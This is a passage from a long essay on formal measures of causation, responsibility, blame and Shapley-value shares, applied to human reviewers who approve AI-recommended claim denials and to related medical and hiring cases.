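Normality also fails to solve a problem that arises when people act on what others have just done. One example from the literature on causation is a poisoner who poisons the coffee only if the bodyguard has already added the antidote. This example led Triantafyllou and colleagues to look for further cases.

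In one example, a poisoner has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water isn't already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Preventing the first poisoning wouldn't be enough to save the victim, because the poisoner would then use his second chance. Under the but-for test, the cause therefore has two parts: the first poisoning and his later decision not to add more poison. The second part is odd, since he held back only because the water was already poisoned.

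In another case, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. A poisoner watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, so the poisoner poisons the wine, and the victim dies. All three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition count the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim lives if we hold the poison fixed in the wine and move the antidote there. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the poisoner would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the result. The verdict gets worse if we use normality to exclude the world in which the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink, because then nothing counts as a cause of the death, not even the poisoner's action.

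Triantafyllou and colleagues add two conditions:

- An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative situation. Otherwise the action belongs to the contingency. This removes the decision not to add more poison.
- The cause and its contingency must be minimal when taken together. Poisoning the wine is a cause by itself, so it can't also serve as the contingency that makes the bodyguard's choice a cause.

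A reviewer could be in the bodyguard's position if she can check only one of two queues, and an automated agent sees which one she chose and sends a wrongful denial through the other. Under the modified definition, her choice of queue has degree 1/2. With the two added conditions, her choice has degree 0 and the agent's choice has degree 1.

The conditions don't help the first reviewer whose colleague is ready to sign if she refuses. To prevent the denial, we still have to change or hold fixed both doctors' actions. The first reviewer would have the same information in the alternative situation, so her approval is the cause. Her colleague would receive a refused file, which did not actually happen, so the colleague's action is the contingency. The first reviewer's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2, as it is under the modified definition.

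The case would be different if the software showed the same reviewer the prompt again whenever she refused, and she would have approved the second time. If we take the recommendation as given, the classical rule adapted to agents gives her a degree of 1/2, because her own later approval counts as a backup. The measures that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose leave an agent's own actions out of the contingency count, so her degree is 1. That is the better answer, because a reviewer shouldn't be less responsible just because she is easier to wear down.

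In the card-game simulation, the largest change in the players' degrees across 250 games ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. These are maximums, so they don't describe a typical game. Nearly all the effect on the classical degree came from the condition on information. The minimality condition changed that degree in only one of the 250 games.

The researchers also knew the simple rules that the players followed, whereas an expert examining a denied claim may not know what a colleague would have done with a refused file. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) deal with such gaps by sampling possible backgrounds that fit the record and averaging the resulting degrees of responsibility. Their search method usually came closer to the true degrees than simpler searches did.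 However, when the record contained too little information about the background, even unlimited computing time might not give a good estimate.

They also suggest thinking of a car's autopilot as Suzy, the supervising driver as Billy, and an injured pedestrian as the bottle. This comparison would be misleading as a way to measure the driver's responsibility, because Billy has degree 0 in the better model. A driver who could have braked but did nothing is more like a reviewer with a veto window, whose inaction has degree 1.

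### When each side brings a model

Halpern calls it "a feature of the definition" that people can disagree about the model. This view works well when the disagreement is about equations. Suppose the developer's expert uses Y = min(R, H), which gives the doctor a degree of 1, and the doctor's expert uses Y = max(R, H), which gives her 1/2. The experts can put a test claim through the payment system with a mark and a refusal, and see whether the insurer pays. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once we have chosen suitable variables, the world determines the equations.

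Checking a model's predictions is less helpful for choosing its variables. The one-variable and three-module models of the program can both correctly predict what happens when someone switches off the program or a doctor refuses, yet the doctor's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest checking whether the verdict stops changing as we add variables. If it keeps changing, a lawyer has grounds to attack any particular model. The verdict that the doctor's denial was a cause, or part of one, passes this check because it holds for any number of modules. Her degree of responsibility fails the check because it is 1/(n + 1) when there are n modules, each sufficient for the outcome.

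The check is more useful for the reviewer who copies the system. On the modified definition, her degree rises from 0 to 1/2 when we add a variable for the program's mark reaching the payment system. Adding further steps along the same route leaves it at 1/2, which is a reason to prefer the fuller model. The case also shows that Halpern and Hitchcock's conjecture that extra variables matter only if they create a new causal path doesn't carry over to the modified definition. They had the 2005 definition in mind, on which her degree is 1/2 with or without the extra variable.

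Halpern later examined this kind of stability in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014). He found the definition "remarkably resilient" but warned that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse. Halpern and Pearl had already said that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on what the model is for. In a dispute over a denied claim, the doctor, the developer and the patient want the model for different purposes.

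Opposing experts may not expose each other's tricks. If they use *Audita*'s rule, the doctor and the developer both benefit from a model with three modules instead of one, because each one's degree of responsibility drops from 1/2 to 1/4. Neither has a reason to object, and the patient may not have an expert. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) raises the problem of who is allowed to create the models, along with the bias of those who do.

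Some of these choices could be fixed before anyone calculates a degree. The outcome could be the injury the patient complains of, and each party could have one variable for each decision it was free to make separately. If the experts use a normality ranking, they could base it on written duties instead of office habits. None of these rules follows from the definition of a cause, so a court or a contract would have to supply them. Without such rules, an expert should at least also calculate the reviewer's degree in the other side's model.

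## What the reviewer and the developer knew or should have known

Under required sign-off, every signature on a wrongful denial has a degree of responsibility of 1, yet most people would blame a doctor who signed the file without reading it more than one who read it for an hour and was misled. Their blame depends on what each doctor knew or could have found out. Philosophers call this the epistemic condition on moral responsibility, which Timpe (2018) describes as requiring some knowledge or belief about the nature of one's choices and their possible results. Chockler and Halpern account for it with a second measure, the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent considered possible.

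### Averaging over possible situations

A "situation" is a causal model M together with a context u. An agent can be unsure about both. A doctor may not know whether a patient has high blood pressure, which is part of the context, or whether a drug is dangerous for people who do, which is part of the equations. Let K be the set of situations that the agent considers possible before acting, and let Pr(M, u) be the probability of each. The degree of blame for an outcome φ that attaches to setting X to x is

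Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M, u, X ← x)

where the sum runs over K, and dr is the degree of responsibility that X = x would have for φ in that situation once the agent had acted.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet and the others hold blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the bullet. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each of the ten considered ten situations equally likely, and his own shot was fatal in only one, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

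The two measures can give opposite results. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has a blank has responsibility 1 and blame 0, and the values are reversed for one who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullet. The ten degrees of blame add up to 1 only because the probabilities that the marksmen assign to having the live bullet add up to 1. If each were convinced that he had it, the total would be 10, so degrees of blame aren't shares either.

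In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor prescribes a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies as a result. The doctor didn't know about this side effect, so the drug did no harm in any situation he considered possible, and his blame is 0. A lawyer might reply that the side effect is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what he would then have known, his blame is high. We could also measure his blame relative to what he believed after the death, when he would think it more likely that the drug was the cause. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used all three standards.

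Blame averages degrees of responsibility, so the earlier disputes about those degrees also affect blame. Suppose Suzy considers four situations equally likely: the bottle is already broken, Billy's rock will hit at the same moment as hers, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. Her degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her blame is 5/8. If we don't allow a contingency in which Billy throws and misses, her degree in the third situation drops to 1/2, and her blame drops to 1/2.

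### A file left unopened

Suppose a reviewer works under required sign-off and knows only that 2% of recommended denials are wrong. When she approves one unread, her degree of responsibility for a wrongful denial is 1 if the recommendation is wrong and 0 if it is right, since then no wrongful denial occurs. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. If something in the file would have raised the chance of error to 60%, her degree of blame by the standard of what she should have known is 0.6.

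The stricter standard raises her blame for some files and lowers it for others. Suppose she approves 1,000 recommended denials, of which 20 are wrong. Careful reading would have cast doubt on 25 of them, including 15 of the wrong ones, and raised no doubt about the other 975. Judged by her own beliefs, her blame is 0.02 for each file. Judged by the stricter standard, it is 15/25 = 0.6 for each doubtful file and 5/975, or about 0.005, for each of the others. The average is still 0.02. The duty to read therefore concentrates her blame on the files where careful reading would have raised doubt, and lowers her blame towards the five patients whose wrongful denials looked sound on paper.

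### What the developer could foresee

We can do the same calculation for the developer. Suppose it tested the system, found that 2% of recommended denials were wrong, and expected reviewers to approve every recommendation. Its blame for a wrongful denial on any one of these claims is also 0.02. If it expected reviewers to catch half the errors, its blame is 0.01. But the developer would also need to justify that expectation, and research on approval fatigue and automation bias gives developers good reason to doubt it.

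If a developer never measured the error rate and assumed it was one in a thousand, its degree of blame is 0.001 if we judge it by what it believed, and 0.02 if we judge it by what a test would have shown. Judging developers only by what they believed gives them a reason not to test. If the developer also tells reviewers that the rate is one in a thousand, and they reasonably trust that figure, the reviewers' blame falls to 0.001 as well, although the patients are no safer.

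*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers often can't foresee a particular harmful output. Even a well-tested system may go wrong when features of a case combine in an unusual way. Developers may also be unable to test for bias against a group, such as people of a given sexual orientation, if the data doesn't record who belongs to it. And developers who knew that their system would sometimes fail may still have done nothing wrong if it was the best anyone could have built.

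The point about foresight is reasonable for a single denial but much weaker for a thousand. If each recommended denial has an independent 2% chance of being wrong and reviewers approve them all, the probability of at least one wrongful denial is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.9999%. The decision to release the system has degree of responsibility 1 for that outcome, so the developer's degree of blame for it is practically 1. The developer could have known that the system would harm some patients, though not which ones. Whether it should have released the system anyway depends on the alternatives, which the degree of blame doesn't take into account.

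### Whose knowledge, and at whose expense

The formula works with any probabilities, so whoever applies it has to choose which to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two cases in which the agent's own probabilities would be the wrong choice. A driver who has had several beers may honestly think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may think a drug safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings sent to him. They say we should "plug in whatever probability distribution we consider most appropriate".

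These cases are easy because the driver and the doctor are to blame for their own ignorance and could have avoided it with little effort. A reviewer may be ignorant because of the pace her employer chose. At ten minutes per file, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 50,000 hours instead of about 100, and no individual doctor could have worked the extra hours. An employer that sets a pace like Cigna's might argue that the reviewer should have read the file, which gives her a degree of blame of 0.6. She could reply that nobody working at that pace would have known more than the general error rate, which gives 0.02. Both calculations are correct, and the formula doesn't determine who should have paid for the extra hours.

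We can, however, calculate the employer's blame for setting the pace. In the example with 1,000 files, reading the files would have prevented 15 of the 20 wrongful denials, assuming that the reviewer refused every doubtful denial. If the employer knew this, its degree of blame for each claim was 15 in 1,000, or 0.015. This is small for one patient, but it applies to every claim the employer sends through the process and doesn't depend on what any reviewer should have known.

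### Blameworthiness and the cost of refusing

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a different measure, the degree of blameworthiness, which compares what the agent did with what else the agent could have done. Let a be the action taken and a′ an alternative. The first step is to calculate how much more likely a made the outcome:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

We then reduce δ if the alternative would have been costly. If c(a) and c(a′) are the expected costs of the two actions, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

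δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0))/N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but his blameworthiness is close to 0 if we give the cost enough weight.

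Suppose our reviewer has read a file, puts the chance of error at 60%, and approves the denial anyway. Nobody else can sign it, so refusing would have reduced the chance of a wrongful denial to 0. δ is therefore 0.6, the same as her degree of blame. Suppose also that refusing would have cost her 30 units more than approving, because of extra work and trouble with her superiors. Her blameworthiness is then 0.6 × 70/100 = 0.42 if N = 100, and 0.6 × 10/40 = 0.15 if N = 40. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that how much cost reduces blame is "somewhat subjective", so an expert for either side could choose an N that favors that side.

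On their account, moral responsibility requires causation as well as blameworthiness, and intention also matters. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action not affected it. A doctor who signs denials only to improve her monthly score would sign them even if the patients were certain to be paid, so she doesn't intend the patients to go unpaid. Her employer may well intend that outcome if the purpose of the process is to save money.

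### Taking part in the harm

Blameworthiness depends on whether the agent made the outcome more likely. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) ask instead whether the agent could have avoided contributing to it. They use legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, although two would have been enough. No single walker was necessary for the rescue, but all three contributed, because each belongs to a pair that was sufficient and would not have been sufficient without her.

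On their theory, a person who acted autonomously is morally responsible for an outcome if she was a NESS cause of it and had a reasonable alternative with a higher "avoidance potential". An option's avoidance potential is the number of ways the other people could be expected to act under which choosing that option would not make her a cause of the outcome. In their main example, two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment. The second was going to shoot whatever the first did, so the first couldn't have saved the victim. The first is still responsible, because he could have avoided being a cause of the death by holding his fire.

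The alternative must also be "eligible", meaning reasonable to demand. Braham and van Hees don't hold a driver responsible for a bank robbery if he gave up the getaway car at gunpoint. Unlike in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the cost of an alternative therefore either removes responsibility altogether or makes no difference. Braham and van Hees leave the question of which demands are reasonable to moral theory. Their 2009 account also assumes that people know everything except what the others will do, so it doesn't apply directly to a reviewer who is unsure whether a recommendation is correct. As Beckers (2019) explains in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, their 2012 version allows for uncertainty by making responsibility depend on whether the agent believed that some reasonable alternative was less likely to cause the outcome.

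*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) combines the two approaches. Under its definition, an agent who causes an outcome is responsible for it if she believed that some alternative would have made it less likely. She is also responsible if no alternative would have made it less likely, but she believed that another action would have left it just as likely and made her less likely to cause it.

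He puts the probability of the outcome first because of an example in which a bomb goes off if either of two assassins turns on a switch. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will do so. If the second turns on his own switch, the explosion is certain, but because of the wiring he causes it only if the first assassin's switch stays off, which has a 40% chance. If he leaves his switch off, there is a 60% chance that the first assassin sets off the bomb through two detonators. One of these works only when the second switch is off, so leaving it off would count as one of the causes. By turning on his switch, the second assassin therefore chooses the action less likely to cause the explosion, and he would escape blame under a theory based only on the chance of causing it.

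### "It would have happened anyway"

These theories differ most on a reviewer whose choice was causally redundant. Suppose she again puts the chance of error at 60% and approves the denial, but this time believes there is a 90% chance that a colleague would sign it if she refused. The probability of a wrongful denial is then 0.6 if she approves and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 if she refuses. If we ignore costs, her blameworthiness is the difference, 0.06. It would be 0 if she were certain that the colleague would sign.

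Her degree of blame depends on which contingencies we allow. If we can suppose that the colleague is willing but doesn't sign, her degree of responsibility for a wrongful denial is 1 and her blame is 0.6, however likely the colleague was to sign. If we can't, her degree of responsibility is 1/2 when the colleague is willing and 1 otherwise. Her blame is then 0.6 × (0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.33, or 0.3 if the colleague is certain to sign.

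For Braham and van Hees, the excuse fails no matter how certain she was. The wrong recommendation and her approval were together sufficient for the denial, but the recommendation alone was not. She could have avoided contributing by refusing, so she is responsible unless it was unreasonable to expect her to refuse.

But their method has trouble with the colleague, because it treats whole strategies as causes. The colleague's strategy is to sign whatever the reviewer refuses to sign. Together with the wrong recommendation, this strategy guarantees a wrongful denial, so the colleague counts as a cause even though the colleague never touched the file. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that such results are counterintuitive and suggest modelling these cases one move at a time.

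Applying the NESS test event by event clears the colleague, but it also implies that the reviewer's refusal would have been a NESS cause of the denial she was trying to prevent, because it would have led the colleague to sign, and the signature would have completed the denial. Beckers calls a similar result absurd, and counts an act as a cause only if the alternative would not have caused the same outcome along the same path or part of it. Her refusal fails this condition because approving would have led to the denial by the same path without the colleague's step. Her approval meets it because refusing would have needed that extra step.

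Beckers also proposes a degree of responsibility, which compares the agent's action with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely. If alternatives tie, we use the one least likely to cause the outcome. The degree is how much this alternative reduces the probability of the outcome, plus α times how much it reduces the probability of causing the outcome, where α is the weight given to causing it. The reviewer's degree is 0.06 + 0.6α if the colleague has a 90% chance of signing, and 0.6α if the colleague is certain to sign.

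The table shows the results when the chance of error is 60%, refusing costs nothing and α = 1/2.

| | Nobody else can sign | Colleague signs with probability 0.9 | Colleague is certain to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of blame, any contingency | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Degree of blame, restricted contingencies | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Braham and van Hees | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
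| Beckers | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.3 |

Beckers gives no value for α, and his measure can exceed 1. If the reviewer were certain that the recommendation was wrong and nobody else could sign, her degree would be 1 + α. The measure is useful for comparing agents but isn't on the same scale as the others.

The excuse succeeds completely only on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, and only if she was certain. Beckers objects with the example of a trained firing squad whose members all have live bullets. If each marksman is sure that the others will hit the prisoner, none of them affects the probability of his death, so none is blameworthy. Ten reviewers who are each certain that one of the others would sign could likewise deny a sound claim without any of them being blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise that individual degrees of blameworthiness can be too low in such cases, and suggest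 also assessing the group as a whole.

Beckers also reports an objection by the philosophers Rosenberg and Glymour to Halpern's modified definition of a cause. They imagine a gang leader who orders an obedient gang to join him in shooting someone. Any one shot would be fatal. Since the gang members do whatever the leader does, the modified definition counts only the leader's action as a cause, a result they call "morally intolerable". A reviewer who copies a wrong recommendation likewise gets a degree of 0 when the program could have denied the claim alone. On Beckers's definition, her approval is a cause of the denial, and she is responsible for the denial if she knew she could have avoided contributing to it by refusing.

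### Frankfurt's cases

The same excuse appears in a long philosophical debate about whether people can be morally responsible if they couldn't have done otherwise. Hunt and Shabo (2012), in *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing*, call the view that they can't the Principle of Alternative Possibilities. Harry Frankfurt attacked it in 1969 with what philosophers now call a Frankfurt case. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Jones fatally poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black was watching and would have persuaded him to shoot Smith if Jones hadn't used the poison. Jones seems responsible for Smith's death even though he couldn't have prevented it.

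Black has the same causal role as the colleague in reserve. The poisoning is a cause of the death under the modified definition, because we can hold fixed the fact that Black didn't step in. Jones's blameworthiness depends on whose probabilities we use. Jones believed that Smith's death depended entirely on him, so by his own probabilities his blameworthiness is 1. If we use the probabilities of someone who knew that Black would succeed, it is 0. Replacing the agent's beliefs with better-informed ones therefore removes the blame here, whereas it raised the lazy doctor's. If we judge a reviewer by what she believed when she approved the denial, she has no excuse if she learns only during a lawsuit that a colleague would have signed.

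Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend the figure of 0 with a case they consider more realistic. Jones votes for Smith in an election, but the army would have declared Smith the winner anyway. If the army was certain to succeed, they find it reasonable that Jones has a blameworthiness of 0 for Smith's victory. They add that nobody could be certain of this, so his blameworthiness should be low but above 0. Nobody could be certain of a colleague's signature either. The election example may seem convincing partly because there is nothing wrong with voting. It is harder to accept the same conclusion about someone who signs a denial she believes is wrong, because she could at least have declined to take part, as Braham and van Hees's sniper example illustrates.

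Braham and Van Hees say in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (*Mind*, 2012) that their theory also handles the Frankfurt example. Beckers disagrees, because their method counts Black's unused strategy as a cause of the death alongside Jones's poisoning.

Beckers's own definition is sensitive to how we describe the backup cause. In an example from his 2019 lecture, Jones injects a patient he dislikes with a medicine that causes a fatal allergic reaction, not knowing that the patient has a disease that would have been fatal without the medicine. Under counterfactual definitions, the injection didn't cause the death. But if the backup is a gunman behind a curtain instead of a disease, the injection is a cause under many of these definitions, including Halpern and Pearl's. Beckers objected that adding one intermediate event shouldn't change who is responsible, so he preferred the plain NESS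 test, which counts the injection as a cause in both cases. Under the definition he adopted in 2023, the injection is again a cause only in the gunman case, because in the disease case withholding it leads straight to death, which is part of the path that the injection took.

The same problem arises for a reviewer if the software automatically overrides her refusals. Her approval is a cause under Halpern's or Beckers's definition if the model has a separate variable for the override, but not if it omits that variable and treats every recommended denial as going out.

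Philosophers still disagree about Frankfurt's cases. Cohen, in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, describes an objection called the Dilemma Defense. According to this objection, if the example assumes determinism, simply asserting that Jones is responsible begs the question against those who think determinism rules out the alternatives that responsibility requires. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends the claim that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have acted otherwise on some occasion. This dispute does little to excuse most reviewers. A reviewer whose colleague would sign in her place can still refuse to sign, even if refusing wouldn't save the patient, so she isn't excused by van Inwagen's condition.

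### Does a reviewer need the system's reasons?

Baum and colleagues defend a different excuse, that the reviewer can't tell what she is doing. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects a Black woman called April for a job because his company's software recommended it. The software is biased against Black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited it, and Herbert reasonably believes it is fair. He knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't morally responsible for the discrimination.

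An explanation of the recommendation could change this. If the software had told Herbert that April's college, hobbies and zip code counted against her, he might have noticed that the college was historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He could then have compared her with similar candidates. He would have had reason to suspect discrimination, even if he couldn't have been sure of it.

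In a second version, Herbert has already put April among his top three candidates, but the software leaves her out of its own three. It might be biased, or it might have found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without the software's reasons, Herbert can't weigh them against his own. Baum and colleagues argue that his decision is then arbitrary whatever he decides, so he can't be directly responsible for it. This would undermine the usual case for having a human reviewer, because the system's recommendation adds nothing when the reviewer agrees with it, and the reviewer can't judge who is right when they disagree.

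One reply is that a reviewer can go by past performance. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but point out that the person and the system may have equally good records, and that it is hard to establish who has been good at choosing employees. Another reply draws on the degree of blame. If Herbert thinks it equally likely that the software is biased and that it has detected something he missed, his degree of blame for wrongly excluding April is 0.5. He can know that he is taking a serious risk with her application without knowing which is true. Baum and colleagues are right that he can't make a well-founded choice, but people can be to blame for taking serious risks with someone else's interests.

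Their argument is also stronger for some systems than for others. A Cigna doctor who knew the program's reason for a denial would still have needed to read the patient's file to find out whether it was justified. The company could already have obtained the missing knowledge. But when a system finds patterns that no reviewer could find herself, the developer may be the only one who can supply the reasons for its recommendations. If the developer doesn't supply them, it is hard to argue that the reviewer should have known them.

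*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) discusses a radiologist who does defer to an AI system with a better track record than his own. He thinks a tumour may be malignant, but the system classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. The radiologist had a good reason to defer, but if he had trusted his own judgement, the patient would have had the biopsy.

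Lang and colleagues consider several arguments that such cases leave no gap in responsibility. If deferring to the system is accepted medical practice, perhaps the radiologist did nothing wrong. Alex London points out that medicine already relies on opaque judgements by experienced doctors and on drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result. Lang and colleagues still think there are gaps, and propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and the companies behind them voluntarily take on some responsibility, even though they are not strictly to blame.

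The radiologist may not have been blameless. If he thought the system was right in 90% of their disagreements, he should have seen a 10% chance that the tumour was malignant, so his degree of blame for leaving a cancer untreated is 0.1. A biopsy would have reduced that risk. The system's better record was a good reason to think the tumour was probably benign, but whether to order a biopsy also depended on how much worse it would be to miss a cancer than to test a healthy patient.

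## Rules that divide responsibility into shares

If two firms owe a patient $350, someone must decide how much each will pay. The Shapley value can settle this because its results always add up to a fixed total, unlike degrees of responsibility, which need not add up to 1. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in the early 1950s as a way to divide what people gain by working together.

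### Averaging over every order

The rule needs a number v(S) for every group S of the parties involved. For a harm, we can set v(S) to 1 if the members of S could have averted it by choosing differently while everyone else followed the same habits and policies as before, and to 0 if they could not. We then let the parties join one at a time, credit each with the change in v when it joins, and average the credits over every possible order. With n parties, the share of party i is

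Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The shares add up to the value of the whole group (efficiency), and parties who contribute equally to every group get equal shares (symmetry). A party who never makes a difference gets 0 (the null-player property), and if we combine two problems, each party's share is the sum of its shares in the two (additivity). The economist Peyton Young later showed that the Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, which requires that a party who contributes at least as much to every group in one case as in another get at least as large a share.

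### Blame for a whole group

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness depends on how much one person's choice changed the probability of the harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use Young's result to repair a weakness in this measure. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake whose fish will all die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each is nearly certain that 10 others will, so he overfishes too. Restraint by any one of them would have made almost no difference, so the measure gives each of the 100 a blameworthiness close to 0. The same applies to ten reviewers who each expect a colleague to sign.

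Friedenberg and Halpern therefore apply the same formula to the group. They compare the actual probability of the harm with its probability if the group had coordinated, for example by imposing a fine for overfishing. The costs are now the group's, including the cost of coordinating, and N still controls how much they matter. If the fishermen have no common language, coordinating might cost almost N, and the group is hardly to blame. If a fine would have been effective at little cost, the group is very much to blame, whether or not any of the fishermen wanted one.

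Suppose ten doctors in one office know that a recommended denial is wrong, and any one of them could complete it. If the total cost of refusing together would have been 20 units and N = 100, their blameworthiness as a group is 1 × (100 − 20)/100 = 0.8. If the doctors are interchangeable, each has a share of 0.08, even though each one's individual blameworthiness was 0.

Another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples shows that these shares measure something different from causation. A bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, but five members vote no. One of the five believes that each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members can raise these chances by pressuring each other. Given her beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and her share is about 0.073. A member with the same beliefs who votes yes still gets about 0.022, since she could have helped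 to persuade the others. Similarly, a doctor who refuses to sign a denial might have a small share of the blame if she could have talked her colleague out of signing it.

The shares add up to a single total only if we calculate them all from the same beliefs and costs. We often want to judge each reviewer by what she herself believed, but then there may be no such total.

Some philosophers also reject the efficiency axiom. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper's 1968 argument, which compares collective responsibility to a delicious stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient contributes a definite amount. If blame sometimes works like this, a group can be to blame for a harm without each member having a share. The Shapley value excludes this possibility by assumption.

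### Shares in the five arrangements

We can now ignore costs and uncertainty and use the simple version of v, which is 1 if a group could have averted the denial and 0 otherwise.

Under required sign-off, the system or the reviewer alone could have averted the denial. Whichever joins first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each joins first in half of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/2. A veto window gives the same shares if the reviewer could have used the veto.

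When there are two independent routes to the denial, neither party could have averted it alone, so v rises only when the second party joins. Each party is second in half of the orders, so the shares are again 1/2 and 1/2.

If the reviewer copies the system, a correct recommendation would have averted the denial, but a refusal would not have. The system gets the credit in both orders, so its share is 1 and the reviewer's is 0.

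When a second reviewer is in reserve, a group can avert the denial if it includes the system or both reviewers. There are six orders:

| Order of joining | Who raises v from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| System, first reviewer, second reviewer | System |
| System, second reviewer, first reviewer | System |
| First reviewer, system, second reviewer | System |
| Second reviewer, system, first reviewer | System |
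| First reviewer, second reviewer, system | Second reviewer |
| Second reviewer, first reviewer, system | First reviewer |

The system gets 4/6 = 2/3, and the two reviewers get 1/6 each.

Unlike degrees, shares distinguish the only voter in a 1–0 election, who gets 1, from a winning voter in a 100–99 election, who gets 1/100. This seems right for voters, but it is awkward for companies because an insurer's sign-off rules can change the developer's share even when the software stays the same. If the insurer requires three doctors instead of one to sign a denial, the system and the doctors get 1/4 each, so the developer's share falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If the insurer instead has ten doctors and any one of them can sign, the system's share rises to 10/11 and each doctor's is 1/110.

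Duplicate channels distort shares too. If the insurer requires one signature and we count three sufficient channels as separate parties, the doctor's share rises to 3/4 and the channels split the remaining 1/4. Counting each company once prevents this, but it doesn't prevent the insurer from adding doctors, because the doctors are separate people.

### A share for someone who was never asked

The second reviewer gets 1/6 despite never seeing the file, because the two reviewers are interchangeable in averting the denial. Each could have averted it only with the other reviewer or the system. The function v doesn't record which reviewer signed.

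We can restore this information by freezing the colleague's signature at 0, as the modified definition of causation allows. A refusal by the first reviewer would then have been enough to prevent the outcome, and the shares become 1/2 for the system, 1/2 for the first reviewer and 0 for the colleague. But freezing the signature also clears the employer, because its policy of sending refused files to a willing colleague then has no effect. The policy's share falls from 1/6 to 0.

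One possible solution is to give shares only to choices that someone actually faced. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) models a system as a set of states with possible transitions between them, and uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility for a single run among the states. In its "optimistic" version, only states that the run passed through can have a positive share. The colleague never had to decide whether to sign, so that decision gets no share, but the employer did decide on its policy and could still have one.

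The same paper also gives an argument for the Shapley value over measures based only on the smallest group in which something makes a difference. Such a measure ranks a state that matters in one group of three above a state that matters in hundreds of groups of four. The Shapley value ranks the second state higher because it includes every group.

However, this broader view makes a share poor evidence of causation. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, compared shares with causation in recommender systems, which choose the films or products that a user sees. In the systems they rebuilt from public data, nine separate routes select candidate items, and later stages merge and rank them. For 258,809 user-item pairs, they worked out what would have happened under every permitted combination of components switched off. Between 93% and 99.6% of the causes they found failed the but-for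 test because the routes overlapped so heavily.

When an item had made the top ten, the component with the highest Shapley score was a cause, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, in 96% to 100% of cases. When an item was missing but at least one component was a cause of its absence, this fell to 25% to 61%. Li and colleagues explain that a Shapley score also counts changes that start from combinations in which the outcome is already different. For example, a route that nominates a missing film can score highly even though it helps the film, because once other changes have brought the film into the top ten, switching the route off would remove the film again. Li and colleagues ignored whether scores were positive or negative, which may have made such mistakes more common.

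### Telling the two halves apart

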